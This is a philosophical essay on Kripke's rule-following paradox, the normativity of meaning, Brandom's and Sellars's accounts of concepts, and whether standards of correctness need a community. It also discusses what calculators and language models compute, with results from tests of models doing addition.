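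According to Jared Warren, Jones means addition if, whenever she is clear-headed, she almost always gives the sum, and her proportion of wrong answers tends towards zero as she does more sums. Requiring a clear head excludes mistakes caused by drunkenness or exhaustion without mentioning meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Jones could fit this description while meaning some other function and getting nearly every answer wrong. But this objection assumes that a clear-headed person could mean one thing and almost always do another, which Warren denies. Smith is a harder case for him, because she is clear-headed and still wrong. Perhaps she would withdraw her answer of 28 after counting out the marbles, but Warren would then need a reason to judge her meaning by her second thoughts rather than her first answers.

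Dispositions can explain more than Kripke allowed, but only once someone has decided which of a person's limitations to ignore. Blackburn ignores death and fatigue but keeps the habit of carrying. The sceptic can ask what makes this the right idealisation, and it is hard to answer without mentioning addition. This supports the claim that dispositions alone do not fix the standard. It doesn't yet support the social-normative view, since Boghossian accepts the same claim and holds that nothing more fundamental explains facts about the content of our thoughts. Kripke called this answer desperate because it doesn't explain how a finite mind could be in a state that covers infinitely many cases, but he did not show that such a state is impossible.

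### Does meaning create obligations?

Kripke thought that almost all the objections to explaining meaning by dispositions came down to the third, that meaning is normative. Opponents of this claim, including Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, accept that words have correct uses but deny that any obligation follows. An egg can be too light to count as large without any obligation being broken. A witness who tells the police that a red car was green has deceived them and perhaps committed a crime, but it is hard to see how she has broken an obligation that comes from the meaning of "green", since she relied on the word's usual meaning to mislead them.

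Daniel Whiting defends the normative view by weakening the obligation it involves. He holds that meaning permits speakers to apply a word correctly and obliges them not to apply it incorrectly, but that other considerations can override both. Someone who breaks a promise in order to save a life still had an obligation to keep it, and a speaker who lies for a good reason may likewise have had an obligation to use her words correctly. Semantic obligations could therefore exist even though people sometimes have good reason to lie, but this doesn't show that they do, because the speaker's obligation could come entirely from the duty to be honest.

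A better answer is that much of Kripke's challenge survives without obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the sceptic needs only the uncontroversial claim that words have conditions of correct application. He can still ask what makes 125 the correct answer and 5 an incorrect one, and the problems of finitude and error are as hard as before. But this is not enough for a defender of the main argument, whose premise is that speakers are *answerable* to a standard. A word could be true of some things and false of others without anyone having to answer for using it wrongly.

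The main argument also depends on norms that give words their meaning in the first place, which Glüer and Wikforss call meaning-determining norms. Obligations that follow from meaning are not enough. Wittgenstein's regress threatens meaning-determining norms, because a speaker who had to understand a norm before following it would already need concepts. The argument can avoid the regress if people can follow norms in practice before they can state them, which is where Brandom begins his theory of commitments.

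### What does a calculator compute?

Kripke's question about idealisation applies to machines as well as people. In a 1984 lecture described by Burgess, he asked what makes it true that a device is multiplying. A device with a fixed amount of memory cannot give the product of every pair of numbers. A Turing machine can, but it is an abstract program with unlimited storage, and any physical device that runs it will sometimes go wrong and eventually break down. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as the function that gives the product for numbers below some enormous N, and zero otherwise. If N is greater than the number of particles in the visible universe, nobody will ever give the device a problem on which the two functions differ.

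We have to know which program the device is running before we can identify its malfunctions, because to malfunction is to fail to do what one should be doing. Returning zero for two gigantic numbers is a malfunction in a multiplier but not in a nultiplier. So we can't show that the device is a multiplier by saying that it would always give the product if it never malfunctioned. With a pocket calculator, we can ask the designers which program it should be running. Burgess says "God only knows" which program the human brain should be running, since nobody designed it.

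This looks awkward for the computational view, since if a device multiplies only because people intend it to, the computation itself depends on people. Some philosophers go further and hold that what a system computes depends on the explanatory perspective observers take towards it. Coelho Mollo attributes this position to Schweizer and Dewhurst and opposes it in *Against computational perspectivalism*. If the position were right, observers' interests would help determine which systems are intelligent, and the computational view would be much closer to the attribution claim than its supporters want.

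Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation is the best-developed attempt to avoid this. In *The Importance of Miscomputation*, he agrees that any theory of physical computation must explain how a computation can go wrong. His example is the flaw in Intel's Pentium processor, which gave wrong results and led to a recall. In *Does Computation Require Representation?*, he defines a computing system as a mechanism whose functions include manipulating its inputs according to a rule. By a function he means a causal contribution to the goals of organisms. On this account, a heart or a brain can fail at its job even though nobody designed it. Computation presupposes a norm, but ordinary causal facts are enough to establish it, and no community has to enforce it.

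It's less clear that the account can distinguish multiplication from nultiplication, since no organism gains anything from products too large to write down. Piccinini can appeal to the mechanism's parts, because an ordinary multiplier contains nothing that checks whether a number has reached N. Egan, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, similarly holds that a computational description idealises but still picks out a real causal organisation. This is Lewis's idea about going on in the same way. It is more convincing for circuits than for meanings, because an engineer can open the machine and look for such a check.

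Examining a system's internal workings does not always settle which function it computes. An adder limited to eight binary digits gives 44 for 200 plus 100, because it has no room for the ninth digit, which is worth 256. It may be adding incorrectly, or it may be correctly computing a function that starts again from zero after 255. Both descriptions fit the wiring, and programmers have uses for both. *How to Explain Miscomputation* sensibly suggests that facts about the system itself determine what it computes, while wider facts determine what it should compute. On this account, the adder computes the function that gives 44, and whether this is a mistake depends on what the adder is for. Only miscomputation then presupposes a norm, which is what a supporter of the computational view needs.

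Piccinini's account doesn't show that a calculator means anything by "+". When a reader asked how his topic differed from Kripke's, Piccinini replied that Kripke is discussing people who follow rules, which many philosophers regard as radically different from what computers do. He added that he thinks the connection is worth exploring. A heart can fail by the norm that applies to it, but it doesn't have to recognise the failure or answer for it. A defender of the social-normative view can therefore accept all of Piccinini's account and still say that concepts require more.

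### When a language model adds

A language model learns from a finite record of how people have used words, so it seems an ideal target for the sceptic. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) draw this comparison in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. Researchers commonly test models on questions that were absent from the training data or are of a somewhat different kind. Barman and colleagues argue that a good score on such a test only makes the finite record longer and doesn't show that the model has acquired the rule.

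Researchers trained several small models on addition and then tested them on longer numbers. Qwen3-0.6B, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, got 76% of new sums of that size right, but none with 21 or 22 digits. When the model was given explicit information about which column each digit belonged to, it got 92% right within the trained range, 73% at 21 or 22 digits and 34% at 23 or 24. In another model, Llama-3.2-1B, extra training raised the accuracy with which the last digit of the sum could be read from the network's internal state from 13% to 85%, but the model still failed on longer numbers.

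Barman and colleagues propose testing abstraction and recursion separately. To test abstraction, they gave ten models 214 school problems, such as one about a woman who collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write the general formula, $(a-b-c)d$, and then apply its own formula to a matching problem about a laboratory that sells ceramic blanks. Two models were almost equally good at solving the matching problems directly, but their results differed considerably when they had to use their formulas. Both did much worse when the numbers were more extreme.

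| Model | Solved directly | Solved with its own formula | With its own formula, extreme numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

To test recursion, researchers gave language models a rule for adding one column at a time and asked them to apply it repeatedly, writing down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those 90 came with a correct series of steps. At 35 digits, it got 39 right. Llama-3.1-70B got 82 right at five digits and none at 35.

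These tests show that a model can give the right answer without carrying out the rule it has in front of it, which an ordinary score conceals. But they don't show that the models failed to grasp the rule. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas but, with extreme numbers, got the right answer in only 90 of those cases. A pupil who writes the correct formula and then makes a mistake in a long multiplication has understood the problem. The 66 correct sums without correct steps may have come from a different method of adding, which would still be addition. All ten models were also well behind the best models of 2026. A model that can write and run programs, as GPT-6 Astra could in one of ARC Prize's setups, can use an ordinary adding routine for a long sum. Barman and colleagues accept that tools may extend the range, and say that this fits their argument because tools add structure beyond finite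 use.

Their results are evidence about generalisation but hardly about meaning. If Kripke is right, a perfect score on million-digit sums would not prove that a model means plus, since some variant of quus would fit the same answers. A collapse at 21 digits doesn't prove that it means quus either, since people who mean plus also get long sums wrong. If dispositions fixed meaning, the collapse would be evidence that the model doesn't mean addition, but Barman and colleagues reject that view. Abstraction and recursion also fail to defeat the sceptic, who can ask what "repeat the step" means, just as he asked about "count". Barman and colleagues propose that these two abilities are what a purely use-based account of meaning lacks, and acknowledge that they have not yet turned the proposal into a working system.

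Barman and colleagues identify one difference between speakers and models that does not depend on test scores. Kripke's own answer to the sceptic relies on a community that keeps correcting its members, whereas a benchmark is a fixed record of past judgments. A speaker who says that 68 + 57 is 5 will hear an objection and can argue back, while a model that gives that answer on a benchmark loses a point. However, they add that a community's corrections determine only which answer is right, and do not explain what ability enables anyone to produce it.

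## Concepts as commitments that speakers answer for

The second step of the main argument is that having concepts, and so having human-level general intelligence, consists in being answerable to standards. The claim about concepts comes mostly from Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. The further claim that general intelligence requires concepts of this kind needs a separate defence.

### Reports and reasons

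A thermometer that reads 20 in a room at 20 degrees is correct but doesn't know the temperature. Sellars (1956), in *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, asked what a person needs, beyond this kind of reliability, to know by looking that something is green. He set two conditions. Her report must have authority, which it has if other people can infer from it that something green is there. She must also recognise this authority, which requires knowing that such reports are reliable signs of green things in normal light. A thermometer meets only the first condition, because it doesn't know that its readings are reliable.

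On Sellars's view, nobody can have the concept of green on its own. A child acquires habits of response one at a time, but she has no colour concept until she has many concepts, including some about lighting and how things look. This seems to lead to a regress, because to make observations she must already know that her reports are reliable, and she could learn that only by making observations. Sellars replied that she needs the knowledge only now. She can remember saying "green" in front of leaves when she was two and cite this as evidence today, even though at two she did not know that the leaves were green. For Sellars, to say that somebody knows something is to place her in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say.

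Sellars also needed to explain how anyone gets into this space, since a child can't understand rules before she learns to talk. He described a kind of behaviour between simple regularity, such as thunder following lightning, and deliberately following a rule. Auerbach, in *Sellars on Following a Rule*, quotes Sellars's 1974 definition of this "pattern-governed" behaviour. It fits a pattern because reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to conform and extinguished the tendency to depart, not because the speaker intends the pattern. A toddler who says "red" at the right moments is behaving this way. Her parents know what she ought to say and correct her, so a standard can apply to her words before she knows about it or can follow it, just as a clock ought to strike on the hour even though it can't follow rules.

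Later, the child learns to move from one sentence to another and from sentences to actions, and these transitions are supposed to give her words their meaning. Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains what the transitions are. Brandom's theory supplies much of the missing detail.

### Labels and descriptions

In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, Brandom (2018) starts with things that respond reliably to their surroundings. Iron sorts environments into two kinds by rusting in some and not in others. A parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things also sorts them, but Brandom denies that it describes anything as red, because it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they cannot be wholly green.

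More reliability would not help the parrot. Brandom imagines a wand that lights up whenever it points at something "grivey". You could use it to find out that cats are grivey and dogs are not, perhaps without ever making a mistake, and still have no idea what you had found out. Coloured stickers on boxes in an attic are equally uninformative until you learn that the owner wants to throw away the boxes with red stickers, keep the green ones and sort through the yellow ones. A red sticker is then informative because you can infer from it that the owner wants to throw the box away.

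The inferences that matter here are mostly what Brandom calls material inferences, which depend on the meanings of words rather than on logical form. Anyone who understands the words can go from "Today is Wednesday" to "Tomorrow will be Thursday" without training in logic. To grasp a concept is to know in practice when to apply it and what follows from applying it. Brandom takes this point from Michael Dummett and uses two sentences to show why the consequences matter: "I will write a book about Hegel" and "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel". A speaker in a position to say one can also say the other, but only the first implies that lightning won't kill him before he starts.

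The theory becomes social with Brandom's account of what a speaker does when she makes a claim. The part described so far doesn't require other people, since a castaway could know that red things are coloured, and a database could link the words "red" and "coloured".

### Keeping score

According to Brandom, to make a claim is to undertake a commitment. The speaker permits others to rely on what she says and must give reasons if they challenge it. She is entitled to the claim if she has a right to it, and two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. Fossen explains in *Politicizing Brandom's Pragmatism* that each participant keeps a separate account of what everyone, including himself, is committed and entitled to, and these accounts can differ. A man who says that the shop closes at five and that it is now six is committed to the shop's being closed,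 whether or not he acknowledges it.

Suppose Ann and Ben are looking at a piece of cloth under a shop's electric lamp, and Ann says it is red.

| Move | Ben's score for Ann | Ann's score for herself |
|---|---|---|
| Ann says the cloth is red | Committed to its being red, and so to its being coloured and not green all over; entitled | Committed to its being red; entitled |
| Ben objects that this lamp makes white cloth look red | Same commitments; no longer entitled | Same commitment; owes Ben a reason |
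| Ann defends her claim by saying she saw the cloth in daylight | Same commitments, plus one to having seen it in daylight; entitled again | Committed to both claims; entitled |
| Or Ann withdraws, saying the cloth only looks red | No longer committed to its being red | No longer committed to its being red |

Ben initially treats Ann as entitled to her claim without asking for proof, since conversation would be impossible if speakers had to justify everything in advance. His objection is also a claim, so Ann could ask how he knows about the lamp. If she successfully defends her claim, Ben can say, on her authority, that the cloth is red.

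Sellars had already described a withdrawal like Ann's in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*. He imagines John, who works in a necktie shop and has only ever seen ties in normal light. After the shop installs electric lighting, John calls a blue tie green, and a customer takes him outside to see his mistake. He eventually learns to say that the tie "looks green". According to Sellars, John is then reporting an experience like that of seeing a green tie, while declining to endorse the claim that the tie is green. Sellars denies that John has found a safer kind of fact to report. If Sellars is right, nobody could learn what "looks green" means without first knowing what "green" means.

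Ann and Ben can also describe the same commitment differently. If Ben knows the cloth is the curtain his mother ordered, he can report that Ann said of his mother's curtain that it was red, even though Ann has never heard of his mother. Fossen stresses this ability to move between another person's commitments and one's own because it lets people with different beliefs talk about the same thing.

The rules for keeping score are less clear than the table suggests. In *Re-Expressing Normative Pragmatism in the Medium of Computation*, Evans describes a program he wrote in which simulated philosophers debate and keep score on one another. He found Brandom's definition of incompatibility too imprecise to implement. If a commitment rules out only the speaker's own entitlement to incompatible claims, Ben cannot remove Ann's entitlement by contradicting her. If it rules out everyone's, two people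 who contradict each other both lose entitlement permanently, whatever reasons they give. Evans stipulated that two incompatible claims can never both have entitlement. His program gives every claim entitlement at first, removes it where claims conflict, and restores it to claims with deeper justifications. Three separate reasons count for no more than one if none has further support. These rules can be implemented, but Brandom allows that both sides in a dispute might vindicate their claims.

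Suppose a parrot sits under the lamp and squawks "That's red." Ben can treat the squawk as evidence that something red is nearby, as he would a photocell's signal, and ignore it once he remembers the lamp. But the parrot has made no commitment for him to record, because it can't defend its squawk or retreat to saying that the cloth looks red. It also keeps no score of Ben's commitments and won't object if he calls a green cloth red.

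The parrot therefore neither grasps what follows from "red" nor takes part in the exchange of challenges. One of these can be present without the other. A trainer could teach a cleverer parrot to add "That's coloured" after "That's red", and never to call the same thing both red and green. Brandom points out that even complicated labels aren't descriptions unless something follows from them, but for this parrot something does seem to follow. If it still lacks the concept, that must be because it doesn't treat one squawk as a reason for another or answer for either. The original parrot lacks both, so we can't tell from its case which one matters.

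### How attitudes create norms

Brandom holds that commitments did not exist until people began to treat one another as committed. *Games and Workshops* (2010), an essay critical of Brandom, discusses his example of a community whose members may enter a certain hut only if they show a particular kind of leaf. Anyone who enters without the leaf may not attend a festival, and if he attends anyway, the others beat him with sticks. The beating is a penalty that an outsider can observe, whereas exclusion from the festival takes away a permission, which the intruder could lose even if he had no plans to go. Brandom suggests that all penalties might be of this second kind, in which case describing them would always require normative words such as "may" and "ought".

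This is one reason Brandom doesn't think he has reduced norms to behaviour. Another is the problem Kripke raised with quus, that any finite stretch of behaviour fits many patterns. Brandom also denies that a claim is correct simply because the speaker or her community thinks so, since neither could then be mistaken. According to Fossen, Brandom's alternative relies on the differences between scorekeepers. Ben distinguishes what Ann thinks she is committed to from what she is really committed to, and Ann does the same for him. Each can also apply the distinction to their own commitments, because either may have to revise a belief. Everyone therefore has the idea of a correct answer that people could miss, although nobody can check the answer from a position outside the discussion. Scorekeeping can also go wrong, as it would if Ben forgot that Ann had seen the cloth in daylight.

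An obvious objection is that this account is circular, since norms come from attitudes that are themselves correct or incorrect. Fossen acknowledges that many commentators have had trouble with this. He suggests that people bring norms into play by engaging with one another, rather than first creating norms and then obeying them. This makes the circularity less troubling as a description of norms from inside a practice, but it doesn't explain how creatures without norms could have started such a practice.

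Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, doubts that commitment is normative. Brandom compares commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission, and Laurier argues that the comparison fails. One difference is that a driver who is obliged to pay a fine is also permitted to pay it, whereas Ann, after Ben's objection, is committed to a claim she isn't entitled to. If "committed" means only that her claim implies certain others, her commitment is a matter of logic, and nobody has to hold her responsible for it. Brandom needs the stronger meaning, in which Ann owes Ben a reason.

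Neither Brandom nor Sellars rejects functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* credits Sellars with the first explicit functionalist treatment of states such as belief. Brandom describes his own theory as broadly functionalist, but he includes what other speakers may do in response as part of a state's role.

### Can two people share a concept?

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore raised two difficulties for theories that explain meaning by inference. The first is holism. Ann may know a lot about dyes and infer things from "red" that Ben would not. If all her inferences contribute to the meaning, she and Ben mean different things by the word, and it is unclear how he could contradict her. A theory could avoid this by counting only the inferences that define "red". But it would then have to separate truths of meaning from ordinary facts, and W. V. Quine persuaded many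 philosophers that no such line exists.

Brandom accepts holism and replies that communication depends on moving between perspectives, as Ben does when he reports what Ann said about his mother's curtain. This describes many conversations between experts and beginners well. But Ben must already know which of Ann's words to match with which of his own, and he can't work that out from her inferences alone if he understands none of them. Looking at the same cloth as Ann helps him match their words, which suggests that communication depends more on the connection between words and things than Brandom's order of explanation implies.

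The second difficulty is compositionality. People understand sentences they have never heard because the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts. But the inferential role of a phrase can depend on more than the inferential roles of its words. Somebody who believes that brown cows are dangerous will infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", though not from "brown" or "cow" alone. If the meaning of "brown cow" depends only on the meanings of its two words, its meaning is not its inferential role.

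Brandom replies that a speaker can derive the role of a complex sentence from the roles of all the simpler sentences together, so she doesn't need to derive it from the sentence's own parts. In 2008 he published a formal logic that works this way for words such as "and" and "not". It shows that a holistic theory can cover infinitely many sentences, but not how someone who has never thought about brown cows immediately understands the phrase "brown cow". The ability to combine familiar ideas into new ones is part of what makes human thought so general, so an account of concepts that can't explain it would be a poor guide to what a generally intelligent system needs.

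### Games and tools

Brandom says that the game of giving and asking for reasons is at the core of language. *Games and Workshops* objects to the word "game". In chess, it is right to move a bishop diagonally only because the players treat it as right. A hammer's proper uses also depend on a community, but carpentry exists to build things. The community can therefore be wrong about how best to use a hammer, and a carpenter who ignores custom may build a better house. Assertions seem more like hammers, since a claim that everyone accepts can still be false. Brandom tries to account for this from within the practice by distinguishing what people take to be correct from what is correct. The essay argues that he has to do so only because he started with a game.

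It also questions Brandom's assumption that a beginner with no goals of her own can join in if she can distinguish what her companions treat as correct from what they treat as incorrect. Treating something as incorrect has no fixed physical form. People may frown, laugh or say nothing, and even a beating doesn't always express disapproval, since it is a proper part of some religious festivals. The essay argues that to recognise disapproval in all its forms, a beginner must already understand situations in terms of what helps or hinders her. The writer's dog, Mac, can do this. He recognises both a neighbour's cocker spaniel and the girl across the street as submissive, although they share no relevant physical feature.

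I find the argument about beginners more convincing than the one about games, because the practice Brandom describes includes perception and action, so reality influences it more than it influences chess. The essay also accepts that nobody could make an assertion unless a community treated some performances as proper. But if it is right about beginners, creatures must be able to act intelligently before they can take part in a practice of making claims. That would weaken the second step of the main argument but leave much of Brandom's theory of assertion intact.

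### Animals and infants

Ancient writers credited the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus with the example of a dog that loses sight of its prey where three paths meet. It sniffs at two of them, finds no scent and runs down the third without sniffing. The dog seems to rule out possibilities and act on what remains. Similarly, a baby who sees a ball roll behind the sofa and crawls after it expects to find it there, long before she can defend a claim about where it is.

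Brandom can say that the dog and the baby behave as if they were drawing inferences but don't treat anything as a reason. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he held that we can make full sense of the beliefs of creatures without language only through the linguistic practices of the people who interpret them. But his example of the stickers makes it harder to exclude animals, because he allows that the consequences of a description may be purely practical, such as throwing a box away. When Mac recognises another dog as submissive, this has practical consequences too. So, as with the cleverer parrot, the difference has to come from answerability rather than from having consequences.

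His other, more relaxed reply is that there is little point in fighting over the word "concept". Animals, infants and some computer programs can be said to have concepts because they apply labels, provided that nobody then credits them with the abilities that come with description. He also distinguishes higher grades of concept use. Someone who says "If the cloth is red, it will clash with the sofa" uses the idea that the cloth is red without claiming that it is, which requires more than describing things one at a time.

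This protects his theory from most evidence about clever animals. But if "concept" can be used more broadly to include what the dog does, lacking concepts in the strict sense is not obviously a failure of intelligence.

### Capability without sapience

Evans gives a reason to think that general capability depends on sapience, or having concepts in Brandom's sense. He describes the Sphex wasp, which leaves its prey at the entrance to its nest while it inspects the inside. If an experimenter moves the prey a few inches, the wasp drags it back and inspects the nest again, and it will do this repeatedly. A computer game character told to wash dirty dishes by hand would have a similar weakness, because it would ignore a new dishwasher. Telling it to get the dishes clean solves this problem, but then it needs to know what makes dishes clean. Evans thinks that broad knowledge of causes requires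 language, and with it the practice of giving and asking for reasons.

He allows, however, that the character need not take part in the practice, because its programmers can work out the causes and give it the results. Its competence would then depend on other people's reasoning, which fits something like the origin claim better than the constitution claim. Mac's case also suggests that a creature can adapt to the effects of its actions without language, though his range is far narrower than a person's.

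A generally capable system probably does need to know what follows from what. The hospital's system must infer from a patient's kidney disease that the usual dose is too high, and reconsider when a new test result arrives. It is less clear why anyone would have to hold the system responsible. If a machine identifies a cloth as red, notices the lamp, lowers its confidence and carries the cloth to a window, it has done everything Ann might have done, even though Ben has not held it responsible.

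A supporter of Brandom might say that the machine has challenged its own claim and then answered the challenge. If so, a reasoner can be sapient without anyone else present, and the constitution claim needs a further argument that such inner challenges count only within a shared practice. If not, the machine is not answerable to others, and the supporter has to explain why this would limit what it can work out or do.

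One explanation is that some tasks consist in undertaking commitments, so a system that cannot undertake them is not fully general. A witness, for example, has to vouch for her testimony, and a negotiator has to make promises that bind someone. But a surgeon who loses her licence cannot lawfully operate either, though she is as skilled as before. The supporter can reply that the surgeon is still a speaker whose claims count, whereas a system without any standing has never made a claim. This reply identifies a real difference in status, but it does not show that the difference is also one in intelligence, which the second step was meant to establish.

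The definition of general intelligence given at the outset includes understanding as well as acting well. A supporter could therefore concede that a system without sapience might act well everywhere, but insist that it would understand nothing. She would then have to say what the hospital's system fails to understand when it works out the implications of a test result, changes the dose and correctly explains the change, and she could not just answer that nobody holds it to what it says.

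## Whether standards of correctness need a community

The third step of the main argument is that only a community's practice of assessment can create the standards that thinkers are subject to. *Normativity and Community*, a chapter on communitarian epistemology, defends a sweeping version of this step, the "community thesis", which holds that rules, conventions and standards of correctness exist only within communities. If this is right, a person who had always lived alone could not get a sum right or wrong.

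### Kripke's community answer

Kripke's sceptic argues that no fact about Jones makes it true that he means addition by "plus" rather than quus, a function that agrees with addition only for small numbers. Kripke takes Wittgenstein to concede this and to ask instead when people may say that Jones means addition, and what good it does them to say it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may say it if Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough, especially for easy sums, and if his mistakes aren't as bizarre as giving 5 for 68 plus 57. Saying it is useful because people need to know whom they can deal with. For example, a customer who hands over a slip marked "five red apples" relies on the grocer to count as she does.

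The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, nothing further accounts for the agreement, since the sceptic could reinterpret any fact that someone cited. A person considered alone has nobody to agree with, so nobody could ever say that he was inclined to answer 125 but should have said 5. Whatever seems right to him is right, so the idea of a right answer doesn't apply.

Kripke's proposal concerns when people may call an answer correct, whereas the third step concerns what makes it correct. A defender might close this gap by saying that the correct answer is whatever the community accepts. Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, compares this idea to an orchestra without a score. If most players are playing notes from a C major chord, someone who plays C sharp is wrong only in the sense of being out of harmony with them. Judgments are different, because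 if everyone else began to say that 57 plus 68 is 5, a lone dissenter who kept saying 125 would still be right.

So agreement can't be what makes an answer correct. The weaker proposal is that communities only treat their members as following rules, and Blackburn argues that this doesn't separate communities from individuals either. A community has done only finitely many sums, so its members may each have understood "plus" differently and just happened to agree so far. If the sceptic's argument works against an individual, it therefore works against a community too. If a community can reply that its members simply see one another as following the same rule, an individual can reply that he sees himself as following the rule he followed yesterday. Blackburn compares the members of a community to the successive moments of one person's life. Ann has to trust that Ben means what she means, just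 as she has to trust that she still means what she meant yesterday.

This is a strong argument against using Kripke's sceptic to support the third step, but it doesn't show that either the individual or the community can answer the sceptic. Blackburn thinks nobody can explain in other terms what it is to follow a rule. On his view, to call someone a rule-follower is to take an attitude towards that person, and a solitary speaker can take the same attitude towards himself.

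### The solitary speaker

Michael Dummett imagined a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth. A Rubik's cube washes up on his island, and he learns to solve it on demand, perhaps only with the help of some rough diagrams. We would naturally say that he follows rules, such as one for when only the last corner is left. Kripke agreed that we can say this, but said that in doing so we take Crusoe into our community and apply our own criteria to him. Blackburn replies that we use our own criteria to describe anything, including a tree on the island, which would be there whatever anyone thought. G. P. Baker and P. M. S. Hacker likewise hold that a practice has to be repeated on many occasions but doesn't need more than one person.

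The cube is a favourable example because Crusoe can see when he has solved it. A defender of the third step could say that when Crusoe fails, he misses a goal but violates no standard, like a chess player who loses by legal moves. But Crusoe can also misread one of his diagrams and later notice the mistake. Even if the misreading happened to solve the cube, so that he reached his goal, he could still notice that he hadn't followed the diagram.

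Sensations are harder, because Crusoe can't go back and look at them. Wittgenstein imagined a man who writes a sign in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation, and asked what could make an entry wrong. Blackburn points out that this man has no use for his entries. Suppose instead that Crusoe records an ache in his knee because it usually comes before a storm. One day he records the ache and the weather stays fine. He may decide it was a different ache, or that the ache is a poor guide to storms. Either way, he no longer thinks that whatever seems right to him is right. Nobody can tell him which conclusion to draw, but a team of weather forecasters whose forecast had failed would face the same kind of choice.

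If the example is coherent, neither the idea of a rule nor the idea of a mistake requires a second person, even if a real child who grew up alone would not learn to do any of this.

### One other speaker

Some philosophers think standards of correctness require less than a community. Claudine Verheggen, building on Donald Davidson, argues that a speaker must have used some of her words to communicate with somebody, but that the two need not mean the same things by their words. Two people responding to the same object can disagree about it, and Verheggen thinks only such exchanges could make anyone aware that she might be wrong.

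Davidson's own argument, as Roden explains in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, starts from belief. To believe that a cat is behind the wall is to hold it true. Davidson thinks that holding something true requires an idea of truth and error, and so the concept of a belief. In his view, a creature can have that concept only if it can attribute beliefs to others, which requires language. A dog may know that its master is home, but nobody can say whether it knows that the president of the bank is home, even if the two are the same man.

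The doubtful step in Davidson's argument is the claim that having beliefs requires having the concept of a belief. Crusoe corrects his diagrams without any theory of what belief is. Davidson could answer that Crusoe has changed only his behavior, but he would then need a reason to deny that Crusoe has changed his mind. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a thinker needs one other speaker and a world that both can respond to, which is much less than a community with a practice of assessment.

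### Function, need and life

Other philosophers look for a source of standards that precedes any community, and Hannah Ginsborg finds it in human nature. In her view, a speaker asked for 68 + 57 is disposed to answer 125 and takes this answer to be appropriate without first grasping a rule that makes it so. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that a pattern of appropriate answers, like a pattern of actual ones, may fit more than one rule.

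In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke–Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), Ruth Millikan describes the male hoverfly, which darts off to intercept passing females. He has to set his course by the speed at which the female's image crosses his eye. Males whose turns fitted a certain formula caught females and left offspring, which is why today's males have the mechanism that produces such turns. A male that turns at the wrong angle therefore fails by a standard that no other hoverfly enforces. A sceptic can invent a second formula that matches every turn hoverflies have ever made but differs at some speed they have never met. Millikan replies that the second formula doesn't explain why their ancestors succeeded. Like Lewis's appeal to natural properties, this reply assumes that the straightforward formula is a better explanation than the contrived one.

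Millikan argues that evolution gave people general abilities to learn and form purposes, and that particular purposes, such as adding, get their standards from the functions of those abilities. This is how she explains standards for skills that people did not evolve to have, such as long division. She accepts the surprising consequence that an exact duplicate of a person, assembled by chance from stray molecules, would have no beliefs because it would have the wrong history. The person and the duplicate carry out the same computations, so her account conflicts with the computational view as well as with the third step.

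Hubert Dreyfus was more interested in how a person picks out what matters in a situation. In *What Hegel Has to Teach Us about AI* (2023), an essay for the Blog of the APA, Jensen Suther finds three requirements in Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do*: a body, a situation and needs. A learner driver learns to feel the difference between first gear and fifth, and to see a traffic jam as an obstacle, because she has a body that can work the car and she wants to get somewhere. A computer may have an objective, such as composing an essay, but on this view the objective comes from its programmers.

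Suther thinks Dreyfus leaves two things unexplained. Dreyfus separates the body that a person experiences from the body that biologists study, and he can't say how they interact. He also holds that skilled action is orderly without following rules, which makes it hard to say how driving well differs from stalling. Suther finds a solution to both problems in Hegel. A living thing maintains itself, and its parts exist for the sake of the whole, so it has a purpose that no designer gave it. Its species provides the standard for whether it is healthy or sick. A lion takes a gazelle as prey and a pack of hyenas as predators because they are good or bad for it, whereas nothing is good or bad for iron, even when it rusts in the damp. If intelligence begins with purposes like these, creating artificial intelligence requires creating artificial life.

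Suther still gives the community a role. Other animals can't question the ends of their species, whereas people live by shared norms that they can contest and revise. A driver, for example, must be able to justify her actions to others on the road. Suther's view therefore contradicts the third step as a claim about all standards but keeps something like it for human reason. These two parts of his view are hard to connect. Self-maintenance explains why poison is bad for a lion but not why 125 is the right answer to a sum, and for standards like that one he has to rely on social norms. He also gives no reason why a purpose of the required kind could never arise in something engineers had built. Hegel's authority can't settle the matter either, because *Intelligence is Always Artificial* (Blog of the APA, 2025) reads him as holding that nothing about intelligence is natural.

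### Commitment and judgment

John Haugeland thought that neither biology nor social conformity could explain how people get things objectively right or wrong. In "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998), he considers birds that have evolved to avoid yellow butterflies because most of them are poisonous. If a bird avoids a harmless yellow one, its detector has worked as it should, so biological function gives no reason to call the bird mistaken. Millikan can reply that the detector's function is to keep the bird from eating poison, and that it fails whenever it makes the bird pass up a safe meal.

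Chess illustrates Haugeland's own account. Suppose a rook seems to have moved diagonally. A player can imagine this but can't accept it, because a piece that moves like that isn't a rook. She checks her memory and asks whether someone knocked the board. If it keeps happening, she has to admit that the game isn't chess. Similarly, when physicists get a reading that their theory excludes, they recheck the instruments and repeat the experiment, but if the reading persists they may have to abandon the theory. In both cases people insist on standards that make some things impossible, so they can discover that they are wrong even when they all agree. Haugeland had complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn", and he takes this commitment to standards to be each person's own, not something she owes her colleagues, even though chess and physics are social activities.

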